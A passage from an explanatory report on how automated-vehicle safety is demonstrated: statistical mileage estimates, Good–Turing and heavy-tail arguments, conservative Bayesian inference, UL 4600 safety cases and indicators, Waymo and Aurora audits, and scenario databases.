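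Redundancy could reduce the required testing even further. If a camera and a radar each miss one trailer in 1,000, independently of each other, both will miss the same trailer one time in a million. Showing this directly would take about 3 million trailers, but a few thousand are enough to test each sensor separately. This reduction depends entirely on independence, which the separate tests do not check. If heavy spray blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the pair will miss trailers about a hundred times as often as calculated.

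The choice of statistical assumptions can reduce the required test mileage without any new evidence about the car. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test. If all rates are equally plausible, the result is the failure-free formula. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to very low rates and would cut RAND's 275 million miles to about 176 million. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates as equally plausible until there is an accepted way to include other knowledge.

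Sequential testing lets the developer evaluate results as they come in, so a single event need not force a restart. It does little to shorten the test in the best case. At 99% confidence, it can require less driving than the failure-free distance only if the developer accepts a more than 92% chance that even a system as good as hoped will fail the test.

Near misses occur far more often than crashes, and extreme value analysis estimates the crash rate from how close those near misses came to a collision. Studies of ordinary driving have used it to predict collision rates that agree with traffic statistics, from much less driving than a failure-free test needs. The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst measures closeness. It is also valid only if crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a car that brakes slightly late, but a car whose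 network does not detect a trailer at all may crash without any earlier near misses.

Developers can also replay recorded drives through new software, but the recordings no longer match once the sensors change. Deliberately difficult routes produce failures faster, but testers then have to calculate how often the same failures would occur on ordinary routes, and the team found no study that had done this for road tests. They conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace driving on real roads. The supplier Continental funded the work and would benefit from shorter tests, which makes this conclusion more credible.

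### Estimating what nobody has seen

A failure rate does not show how many kinds of failure have yet to appear. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, partly addresses this by estimating the chance that the next event is of a new type. That chance is about the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events so far.

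Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 odd events, and engineers have sorted them into types, 60 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next event will be of a new type is about 60/2,000, or 3%. This is because if one event were removed at random, there would be a 60 in 2,000 chance that none of the other 1,999 shared its type. If an odd event happens every 100,000 miles, the fleet should meet a new type about every 3.3 million miles.

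This estimate works only if the events are independent and future traffic resembles past traffic. If 50 cars pass the same overturned lorry, they add 50 events of one type, and the record looks more complete than it is. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort events, because with finer distinctions, more types will have occurred only once. It does not show whether the next new type will be harmless or deadly.

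*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to estimate when engineers have seen every type of traffic scenario and can stop collecting data. It treats this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of picture cards a collector must buy to complete the set. Engineers sort recorded traffic into types, such as lane changes, and count how often each occurs. They then add a hypothetical undiscovered type with an assumed frequency. A computer draws samples at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many samples are enough in, for example, 99% of runs. If the fleet has already collected more samples than that without finding a new type, the engineers can stop.

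In one example with invented data, a fleet has collected 50,000 samples of motorway traffic, which fall into 45 types. For a type that makes up one sample in 10,000, the simulation shows that the fleet needs 46,561 samples at the 99% level, so it has enough. For a type that makes up one sample in 100,000, it needs 512,982 and must collect more.

The failure-free formula gives almost the same answer, −ln(0.01)/0.0001, or about 46,052. The answers are close because, when the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, the result depends almost entirely on the wait for that type, and it hardly matters whether there are 15 known types or 45. The simulation is more useful when many of the known types are also rare, as in the team's second example of city traffic.

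The guarantee covers only types at least as common as the assumed one. Suppose another 1,000 types each make up one sample in a million. After 50,000 samples, the fleet will have met about 49 of them. The remaining 951 will together account for roughly one sample in 1,050. The Good–Turing estimate can detect such a group, because about 48 types will have occurred exactly once, and 48/50,000 is close to their true share.

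Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independent samples and have no firm basis for choosing the frequency of the hypothetical type. They also warn that collecting more data in the flatlands will probably not reveal what happens in the mountains. Their types are also broad, so a type can count as seen while a hazardous case within it, such as the trailer in low sun, remains unknown.

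### The heavy tail

Many developers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that how well this works depends on how many different things can go wrong. Suppose a car has one hazardous event per million miles, and its developer perfectly fixes each type of event after it first occurs. If there are N equally likely types, each occurs once every N million miles on average. After 10 million miles, the chance that a given type has not yet occurred is e^(−10/N), which is also the share of the original risk that remains.

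| Number of types | Average distance between events of one type | Risk remaining after 10 million miles | Hazardous events after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million miles | 37% | One per 2.7 million miles |
| 100 | 100 million miles | 90% | One per 1.1 million miles |
| 1,000 | 1 billion miles | 99% | One per 1.01 million miles |
| 10,000 | 10 billion miles | 99.9% | One per 1.001 million miles |

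More driving helps less than one might expect. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considers a car that has one event per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 types of event, each occurs about ten times, and with luck the developer can fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, only 1% of them occur during testing, and fixing those improves the rate to one event per 1.01 million miles.

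Before any fixes, the cars in the table all have the same failure rate, so mileage alone cannot distinguish them, but the Good–Turing estimate can in principle. Each car has about ten events in 10 million miles. With 10,000 types, almost every event will be of a different type, and the estimate will be near 100%. With ten types, about 3.7 of them will have occurred exactly once, which gives an estimate of 37%, the same as the remaining risk. However, ten events are too few for a reliable estimate. The method also requires engineers to keep counting a situation after they have fixed the car's response to it, because otherwise every type will appear to have occurred only once.

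Only data can show whether real traffic has such a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of rare types that together carry much of the risk. Koopman put a question mark after the term on his 2018 slide. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he is more confident and writes that companies have found too many rare cases to catch them all. He adds that they need to catch only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

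The argument depends mostly on whether each fix works for only one type. If every fix also covers 1,000 related types, then 10,000 types behave like ten, and 37% of the risk remains instead of 99.9%. It is reasonable to hope for this with learned components, because a network trained on several strange vehicles may recognise another. But Koopman notes that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant for, and that new cases keep appearing. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) proposes a car that can tell when it has met a surprise and remain safe without knowing what it is. A developer cannot establish this ability by counting fixed failures.

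### Adding what is known before the first mile

The failure-free formula uses no information about the car except the miles it has driven, but developers usually know more. For example, they may have verified a simple monitor that stops the car when its main software plans something dangerous. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but it requires a prior distribution over all possible failure rates, and nobody can credibly say how plausible each one is.

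Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less than a full prior distribution. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a target failure rate, their confidence before road testing that the car meets it, and the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method bases its claim on the one that gives the least favourable result.

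Suppose the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than RAND's human benchmark, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as the benchmark. As long as there are no deaths, the least favourable prior assumes that the car either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than the benchmark. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal and p the benchmark, the confidence after n miles without a death is

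θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

With a prior confidence of 90%, the developer needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. At 50%, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's, and at 10% it is 476 million. Prior knowledge can therefore save a lot of driving, but an assessor who starts out sceptical will require more miles than the simple formula gives.

A single death greatly increases the mileage required. If the lowest possible rate is one death per 10^15 miles, a figure Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration, the developer who began with 90% confidence now needs about 1.6 billion miles. Under the prior that is now least favourable, a car that meets the goal is practically perfect and would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

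The calculation still assumes independent miles and a constant rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous test failed. This matters when failures come in clusters, for instance when low sun dazzles a whole city's fleet. A long run without failures may then mean only that no cluster has happened yet.

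Poor records can also undermine the result. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets the car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that if the log records errors without their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims. The type can be hard to record because, once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it by simulation.

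The biggest difficulty is justifying the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many earlier systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. Such a record may exist for a simple monitor, but there is hardly any for a large perception network. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message from one of the people behind the method to a mailing list of safety engineers, acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence. A developer who starts from 90% has to justify that number with evidence from outside the road test.

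## Evidence set out as an argument: UL 4600 and safety cases

Developers justify numbers like this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts with a claim about the whole system, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on the streets of one city. The developer breaks this claim into narrower ones until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the narrow claims and why the broad claim follows from them. Without it, someone reading the test reports could not tell whether the developer had run the right tests.

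Other industries used safety cases first. British law has required offshore oil operators to produce them since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), from the driverless truck developer Aurora, also lists nuclear power, aviation, rail and medical devices as industries that use safety cases.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 lists what the safety case for a driverless vehicle has to address. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the idea came up after a UL event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The chief executive of Edge Case Research, a safety engineering company, spoke at the event, and Koopman, its chief technology officer, became the standard's lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts voted to approve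 the text. Its members came from companies such as Uber, Aurora and Nissan, as well as the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group.

"We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering about UL 4600. "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard sets no passing score for driving and does not prescribe a type of sensor or a maximum crash rate.

Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. These are graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Roughly speaking, a developer may never skip a mandatory topic, needs a good reason to skip a required or highly recommended one, and may treat a recommended one as advice. The lists also include examples and pitfalls, which are mistakes to watch for. Some prompts are quite specific, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle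 or black tyre treads lying on freshly laid black asphalt.

UL (2023) gives the example of a building on fire, with hoses across the road, dead traffic lights, and injured people calling robotaxis to take them to hospital. The developer has to consider this situation and argue that the risk is acceptable, but does not have to build a car that can pick these people up. Developers often make this argument by excluding such situations from the operational design domain, but they must then also argue that each exclusion is safe.

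UL gives the example of a developer that excludes snow but argues that the car can stop in its lane if unforecast snow starts during a trip. Stopping in a lane is risky, so the developer also provides evidence that it snows too rarely in that location for the occasional stop to matter. This argument might hold in Phoenix but would certainly fail in Buffalo, where it snows often.

The safety case covers more than the vehicle. If the car depends on a cloud-based route planner, or on mechanics who clean its sensors, these are also part of what UL calls the "item". Work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can be used as evidence. For example, the earlier analysis of a camera in low sun would support one claim among many. UL 4600 also sets requirements for machine learning, including its training data.

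The main omission from UL 4600 is human supervision. The standard covers whether a car responds properly to commands from a remote driver, but not whether driving it remotely is safe. Similarly, if a car is designed to give a person ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers a handover after only seven seconds, which would violate the design, but not whether ten seconds is enough. A developer that relies on people to drive or supervise therefore needs evidence beyond what UL 4600 covers.

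### What conformance means

A company establishes conformance through its own audit and an independent assessment. The assessor may be an employee, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. There is no certificate, and Koopman said that when the assessor signs off, only the people in the room know about it. The company might not announce that it conforms.

A company conforms to UL 4600 when it has an argument covering the topics in the standard and an assessor has accepted that argument. Conformance does not mean that the car has passed a driving test. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects developers to add topics that the standard's lists leave out. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both conform even if one tolerated twice as much risk as the other.

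Companies sometimes describe UL 4600 as stricter than it is. In a statement that UL Standards & Engagement reprints, Gatik, which runs delivery trucks for retailers such as Walmart, praises the standard for "dictating a level of safety" without insisting on a technology. The standard doesn't insist on a technology, but the claim that it dictates a level of safety contradicts UL's own account.

Developers may fill in the 291-page list without thinking, as has happened with safety cases before. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that drawing up the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Those responsible assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they missed serious, long-standing design flaws.

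Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them in-house and rename them "risk cases". Koopman responds similarly to complaints about the length of UL 4600, saying that developers need to address only what matters for their vehicle. That is a fair reading of the standard, but it relies on developers to judge what matters, and the Nimrod's safety case failed because that judgment was lacking. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily fail in the same way by assuming that its cars are already safe.

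### Pedestrians at night

Suppose a robotaxi drives on mapped city streets at up to 50 km/h, and its developer claims that it avoids pedestrians at night within this domain. The claim needs a numerical limit on failures, because no car can avoid every pedestrian. The developer calculates from its acceptance criterion for collisions that the car may detect a pedestrian too late in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. An encounter is an occasion when someone is in the car's path or about to enter it.

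At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres in the half second it needs to react. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres, so it needs about 23 metres to stop. The developer adds a margin and counts any detection at less than 30 metres as late.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian at 30 metres or more in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 recorded night encounters without a late detection; track tests with dummies in dark clothing |
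| After detecting a pedestrian at 30 metres, the car stops or steers clear | Braking tests on dry and wet roads; simulation of the planner |
| If it cannot see 30 metres ahead, for instance in fog, the car slows until it can stop within the distance it can see | Track tests in artificial fog and with the street lamps off |

The figure of 30,000 encounters comes from the failure-free formula at 95% confidence. To establish where the pedestrians were in those recordings, the developer paid people to mark them in the camera images. If a man in a black coat was not visible in the images, the people marking them missed him too, and the record contains no late detection. This possibility is a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. The developer has to answer it or openly accept it as remaining doubt.

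To answer it, the developer could repeat the drives with a thermal camera, which picks up body heat. Suppose the developer records another 30,000 encounters and finds six pedestrians whom the car detected late. That is 1 in 5,000, twice the permitted rate, so the defeater has refuted the subclaim. The developer might then cap the speed at 30 km/h on unlit streets, where the car can stop in 10 metres. A detection would then count as late only at a much shorter distance, and the developer would have to collect evidence for the new claim.

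A second problem is that the argument is incomplete. Each of the three subclaims assumes that the pedestrian is in view early enough, so all three could be true and the car could still hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. More test drives supporting these subclaims would not fix this. The developer needs a fourth subclaim, perhaps that the car slows down beside parked vehicles.

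Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has warned that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and may write the case afterwards to highlight whatever turned out well. She would rather they tried to show that the system is unsafe.

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo (2023) accept that safety cases naturally tend towards this bias. Their remedy is to publish the method, and they decided what would make a safety case credible before they wrote a formal one. This makes it harder to change the criteria to fit the results, but outsiders still cannot check whether the company left out unfavourable results. Searching for defeaters deals with Leveson's objection more directly, provided that the people searching gain something from finding them,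 unlike an engineer whose bonus depends on the release date.

### Indicators for hazards that nobody listed

Even a well-argued safety case will leave out some hazards. UL 4600 addresses this mainly by requiring developers to keep testing the case's claims after release, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, this shows that the claim is false, and the developer then has to find out why and change either the car or the claim.

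For the robotaxi, a suitable SPI is the share of night encounters in which the car detects a pedestrian late. The fleet can measure this without anyone getting hurt. Even if the car first detects a pedestrian at 12 metres, it usually has time to swerve or at least slow down, and the recording shows where the pedestrian was in the preceding seconds. If the pedestrian had been in clear view since 40 metres, the developer counts the detection as late.

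Suppose the fleet has 200,000 such encounters a month. The claim then allows an average of 20 late detections a month. A count of 25 would be only weak evidence against the claim, since a fleet exactly at the limit would have at least that many in about one month out of six. The same fleet would have 45 or more only about once in a million months, so a count of 45 would show that the claim is false.

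An SPI works even if nobody knows the cause of a failure beforehand. For example, the network might fail to recognise people under large umbrellas, which nobody at the company thought to test. ISO 21448 classes this as an unknown hazardous scenario, and the SPI responds to it as readily as to a known one. The SPI also works when the world changes after release. UL 4600 explicitly covers new types of objects and new behaviour on the road, such as electric scooters becoming popular.

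An SPI can help with a heavy tail of rare causes. If a thousand different triggers each delay one detection a year, engineers won't see a pattern, but together the triggers add 1,000 late detections to the year's count. The developer would know that the claim is false, but not how to fix the car.

An SPI is limited to what it measures. If the car never detects a man lying in the road, it records no late detection, and the figure stays low until the car hits him. The developer therefore needs other indicators that do not depend on the same network, such as signals from contact sensors or complaints from the public. A hazard that relates to no claim may also have no indicator. Because in-service SPIs work only after release, people on the street bear the risk while the developer learns. With a well-chosen indicator, the company can learn from hundreds of late detections before anyone dies,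 but it is then correcting the safety case after release, which cannot replace the evidence needed for release.

Companies also use the term more loosely. Aurora defines SPIs as metrics that signal potentially elevated risk, such as hard braking. A single hard stop may be the right response, but Aurora's engineers investigate if the rate differs from what the company expects. Although this is a useful warning, a rise in hard braking does not by itself make any particular claim false, so Aurora's example is weaker than an SPI whose threshold the company has committed to in advance.

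### Safety cases at Waymo and Aurora

Favarò and colleagues divide Waymo's hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from how engineers built the vehicle, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards are the remainder, such as badly secured cargo. Waymo writes its claims in a table in ordinary language. Reviewers check the case from the top down, asking whether the acceptance criteria are reasonable and together support the main claim, and from the bottom up, asking whether each method produces trustworthy evidence and covers enough situations.

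The paper describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, deals more directly with the decision on release. It describes twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new version. One criterion compares the car with a model of human driving in conflicts that other road users start. Another compares its predicted collision rate with that of human drivers at each level of severity. The reviewers consider all twelve together because Waymo believes nobody can yet combine the risks from such different sources into a single figure.

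The criterion for severe harm deals partly with unknown hazards. Waymo checks how well it has covered the foreseeable scenarios that could seriously injure someone and how often it still discovers new ones, which resembles the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate. Finding few new scenarios is reassuring only if the company has searched where they are likely to arise.

The 2025 paper gives no targets or numerical benchmarks. It argues that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure, and refers to other publications for how Waymo set some of its targets. The need for agreement is a reasonable argument against proposing one benchmark for the whole industry, but a less convincing reason to withhold the thresholds that Waymo's own cars had to meet. Without those thresholds, readers know what the company assessed but can't tell what results it would have accepted.

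Aurora has published a general framework of claims under five principles, including that the truck is proficient in normal driving and that it fails safely. It derives a separate safety case for each use from this framework. The case for trucks with a trained operator in the cab includes claims about how Aurora hires and trains operators. The case for driverless trucks has to replace those claims with others. Aurora reported in 2025 that it was close to completing the driverless case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston.

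Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* requires two forms of evidence for each of the company's claims. Product evidence includes test results, while process evidence shows that the people who produced them worked with enough rigour and independence. For the pedestrian claim, the 30,000 encounters would be product evidence, and a review of how people marked the images would be process evidence. Such a review might well have found the problem with the black coat.

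The public sees little of the evidence. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Aurora and Waymo, about their remote staff, all seven refused to disclose how often these staff help the cars, according to a report from his office. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objects to a bill in Congress that would require companies to write safety cases but might never require them to show these to the government (Land Line, *Don't take the driverless trucking company's word for it, OOIDA says*, 2026). Truckers have a commercial interest in keeping driverless trucks off the road, but the objection is sound, because a safety case can expose weak reasoning only if somebody outside the company can read it.

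Developers can reply that a complete case contains trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. That justifies withholding parts of it from the public, but not from an authority, which can read confidential documents without publishing them.

Secrecy also makes it harder for newcomers to learn what a good safety case looks like. According to a notice in the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UL's technical committee scheduled a discussion for 23 April 2026 of proposals that included an annex with an example safety case. An example would help small companies in particular, although some would probably copy it, which could turn the safety case into a paperwork exercise. UL originally expected to update the standard about once a year, but by June 2026 it had not replaced the third edition, from March 2023.

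### Who checks the argument

A few companies have recently let outsiders examine their safety cases. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies on everything from writing claims to managing the whole process, and interviewed employees to check that they follow them. They found that the programme satisfied an industry best practice and ISO 15026-2, a general standard for assurance cases. They did not assess it against UL 4600. The audit is evidence that Waymo manages its safety case in an orderly way, but it does not show that the claims in it are true.

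The review of Aurora in early 2026 went further. Edge Case, the current name of the firm that helped UL develop the standard, spent three months comparing Aurora's safety case with UL 4600 and other documents. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it selected itself. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with best practice and actively maintained. Sampling is a sensible way to check a large case, but it can miss a single bad claim. If one of 200 claims rests on worthless evidence and the reviewers check 40 at random, they have an 80% chance of missing it.

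Aurora paid for this review, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. The press release discloses the board seat and says that he had no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. Nat Beuse, Aurora's chief safety officer, was an early member of the UL panel that approved the standard. None of this shows that the reviewers were lenient. Few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and an assessor that approves a dangerous truck risks its reputation. Still, an assessor that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was, because the announcements about Waymo and Aurora mention no weaknesses that the auditors found, although a careful auditor would probably find some in a case with hundreds of claims.

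Other reviews are at an earlier stage or narrower in scope. Torc, another truck developer, has hired Edge Case for a series of assessments (Torc, 2025). Autonomous Vehicle International describes TÜV SÜD's preliminary review of Gatik's approach as a progress checkpoint.

It is also unclear how much safety cases improve safety. Leveson complained in 2011 that most writing on the subject offers opinions or instructions, with hardly any data on whether the method works. Such data would be hard to collect because a fair test would compare similar companies with and without safety cases, and those that write careful ones probably also test more and hire better engineers. A lower crash rate would therefore not show that the safety case had caused it. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from individual instances in which a developer found a gap by writing down the argument, then closed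 it. Companies could publish such examples without revealing much about their technology.

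## Scenario databases and what coverage means

A developer has to explain in its safety case why its tests cover enough situations, so it needs an organised collection of situations to test against. Scenario databases provide these collections, drawing on recorded traffic, accident files and experts' ideas of what could go wrong. The developer can then claim that its tests cover, say, 90% of a database. How useful that figure is depends on how the database's creators divided traffic into entries.

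### From a sentence to a test case

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario uses ordinary words, for example to describe a cut-in, where a car in the next lane moves in ahead of the automated car. A logical scenario turns this into parameters with ranges, such as a gap of 1 to 120 metres between the two cars. A concrete scenario fixes every value. In one concrete cut-in, the gap is 15 metres, the automated car travels at 30 metres per second and the other car at 24. The gap shrinks by 6 metres every second, so the cars collide after 2.5 seconds unless one of them reacts.

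Logical scenarios link functional scenarios, which people can discuss without a computer, to concrete scenarios, the only kind a simulator can run. The logical level is also where a database can record how often each parameter value occurs.

Someone also has to decide what a scenario description should include. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorways, used a six-layer model for this. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to cities.

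| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, traffic lights |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, guardrails, trees, street lamps |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings, a fallen tree |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, a tree as it falls |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, wind, light, ice on the road |
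| 6. Digital information | Whether a traffic light is red, messages between vehicles |

In the earlier example of a trailer in low sun, the trailer belongs to layer 4, even though it is stationary, and the sun belongs to layer 5. An engineer testing only the planner can often leave out layers 2 and 5, which mainly affect what the sensors detect.

The definitions of the layers have changed over the years. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) gives the earlier PEGASUS version, in which layer 2 is traffic infrastructure. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) puts traffic law in layer 2, although Scholtes and colleagues wanted the model to describe only what an observer can see, without norms. A search for "layer 2" could therefore return guardrails from one database and speed limits from another.

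The ISO 34501 to 34505 series is meant to reduce such confusion. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary, and ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. ISO 34503 gives a scheme for describing an operational design domain, and ISO 34504 lists tags for sorting scenarios. ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them.

ISO 34502 uses an approach developed by Japanese carmakers to sort the causes of critical scenarios by the part of the driving task they disturb. A cut-in is a traffic disturbance, because another road user forces the car to respond. Low sun is a perception disturbance. A gust of wind or a wet road is a vehicle-control disturbance, because the car may no longer move as its computer commands. These three categories cover almost any cause, which helps a team notice if it has considered only other cars. The team still has to find the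 causes in each category and combine them, since a single scenario can involve all three, such as a cut-in on a wet road in low sun.

### One cut-in in numbers

Suppose the logical scenario has three parameters: the gap, the automated car's speed, and the other car's speed as a fraction of the automated car's speed. With ten values for each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 concrete tests. Adding rain, light, road friction, lane width and other parameters, for a total of ten, gives 10 billion tests. At one second per simulation, a single computer would need more than 300 years to run them.

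Even the 1,000 tests form a coarse grid. If ten gaps are evenly spaced from 1 to 120 metres, the first three are about 1, 14 and 27 metres, so a car that fails only at gaps of 5 to 10 metres could pass every test.

Describing a scenario with fewer parameters reduces the number of tests but may leave out what made the scenario dangerous. UN Regulation 157, for lane-keeping on motorways, describes a cut-in by a car that holds its speed, which leaves out any braking after the lane change. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) measured the effect of such choices. It simulated 362 recorded cut-ins from German motorways, each with ten different starting distances, and compared the results with those for seven simplified versions. The choice of version significantly changed which simulations failed, and some alternatives came closer to the recorded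 cut-ins than the regulation's version. The size of the effect also depended on the driver model and the definition of failure, so there may be no set of parameters that suits every car.

A count of failed tests is not yet a failure rate, because the tests represent situations that differ greatly in frequency. To get a rate, engineers need to know how often cut-ins happen and how common each combination of values is:

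failure rate = e × Σ p(x) f(x)

Here e is the number of cut-ins per hour, p(x) is the share of those with values x, and f(x) is the chance that the car fails the test with those values.

Suppose the car fails 40 of the 1,000 tests, but the situations in those 40 make up only 1 in 10,000 real cut-ins. With 4.7 cut-ins an hour, the car fails about once every 2,100 hours. An engineer who wrongly treated all 1,000 tests as equally likely would estimate a failure about once every five hours.

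The figure of 4.7 comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They found 297 cut-ins in 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on a fixed route. They drew scenarios from the measured distributions and simulated them with a model of a skilled and attentive human driver. Multiplying their frequencies by their collision probabilities gives the rates in the last column.

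| Scenario | Frequency per hour | Chance of a collision | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 1 in 1,280 | One per 62 hours |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 1 in 485 | One per 103 hours |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 1 in 390,000 | One per 84,000 hours |

These rates are much too high for real drivers, who have about one reported crash per 530,000 miles by Kalra and Paddock's figures, or one every 13,000 hours at 40 miles per hour. The simulated driver would crash every 39 hours in these three scenarios alone. This may be partly because the statistical method smooths the data and so allows for closer cut-ins than any recorded. The driver model is also simple, and de Gelder and Op den Camp say that using the method on real systems would require evidence that the simulations are realistic. Without that evidence, the benchmark could be dangerously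 lenient, since an automated car that collided in one out of 500 cut-ins would match the "skilled" human.

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) started from 414,770 recorded cut-ins, described by distance and relative speed. It ranked combinations of the two by how often they occur and how hard they are to handle, then kept the 342 most critical, about a tenth of the total. Such a library saves a lot of testing, but the ranking depends on a model of how a car responds, so an automated car with an unusual weakness might fail in a scenario that was left out.

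A database can also store a limit on harm along with the statistics. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes this for MUSICC, a British database. Each functional scenario would have a frequency and a distribution of values, and the estimated rate of harm would have to stay below a tolerable rate for each level of severity. Because the limit applies to each functional scenario separately, the total harm allowed depends on how the list of scenarios is drawn up. A developer could double its allowance for cut-ins by splitting them into those from the left and those from the right. The authority should therefore fix the list, or set a limit for the total as well.

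### Where the ranges end

The parameter ranges also need limits to exclude unrealistic scenarios. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) set these limits by how often a car would meet a scenario outside them. If one such encounter is allowed per 10 hours of driving, the range for cut-ins has to include gaps down to 3.1 metres and vehicles as slow as 70% of the car's own speed. At one encounter per 100 hours, the limits widen to 0.9 metres and 10%.

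At a rate of once in 100 hours, 8,000 robotaxis on the road would together meet 80 such cut-ins every hour. A large fleet would therefore need a far stricter limit, and a stricter limit requires more data. As a rule of thumb, a limit of once in a million hours requires about a million hours of recordings.

The limits also depend on the statistical method. When de Gelder and Op den Camp looked only at the speed ratio and fitted a distribution to its extreme values, the two limits were 81% and 42% instead of 70% and 10%. The methods estimate slightly different things, and 63 hours of data is too little for either to reveal much about rare events. A developer could pick whichever range its car handles better, so it should choose the method before it sees the test results.

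### The databases

Several countries have built their own collections.

| Database | Who runs it | Main sources | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetWise | TNO, a Dutch research organisation | Recorded driving, with statistics on frequency | Developers and authorities working with TNO |
| Safety Pool | University of Warwick, United Kingdom | Expert analysis, accident records and recorded driving | Registered developers, researchers and authorities |
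| ADScene | French carmakers and research institutes | Expert knowledge and recorded driving | French industry and its partners |
| SAKURA | Japan Automobile Research Institute, with government support | Recorded traffic, mostly on motorways | Japanese carmakers and rule-makers |
| CATARC's scenario library | China Automotive Technology and Research Center | Recorded driving and accidents in China | Chinese carmakers and test bodies |

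A database built from recorded driving can show how often a scenario occurs, but it contains few crashes. Accident records, such as the China In-Depth Accident Study and its German counterpart, show what has hurt people. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found both among the sources used in research on critical scenarios. Because these records cover crashes by human drivers, they are unlikely to include errors that an automated system might make, such as mistaking a road sign for a vehicle. Experts can add scenarios that have never happened, but they cannot say how often these would occur.

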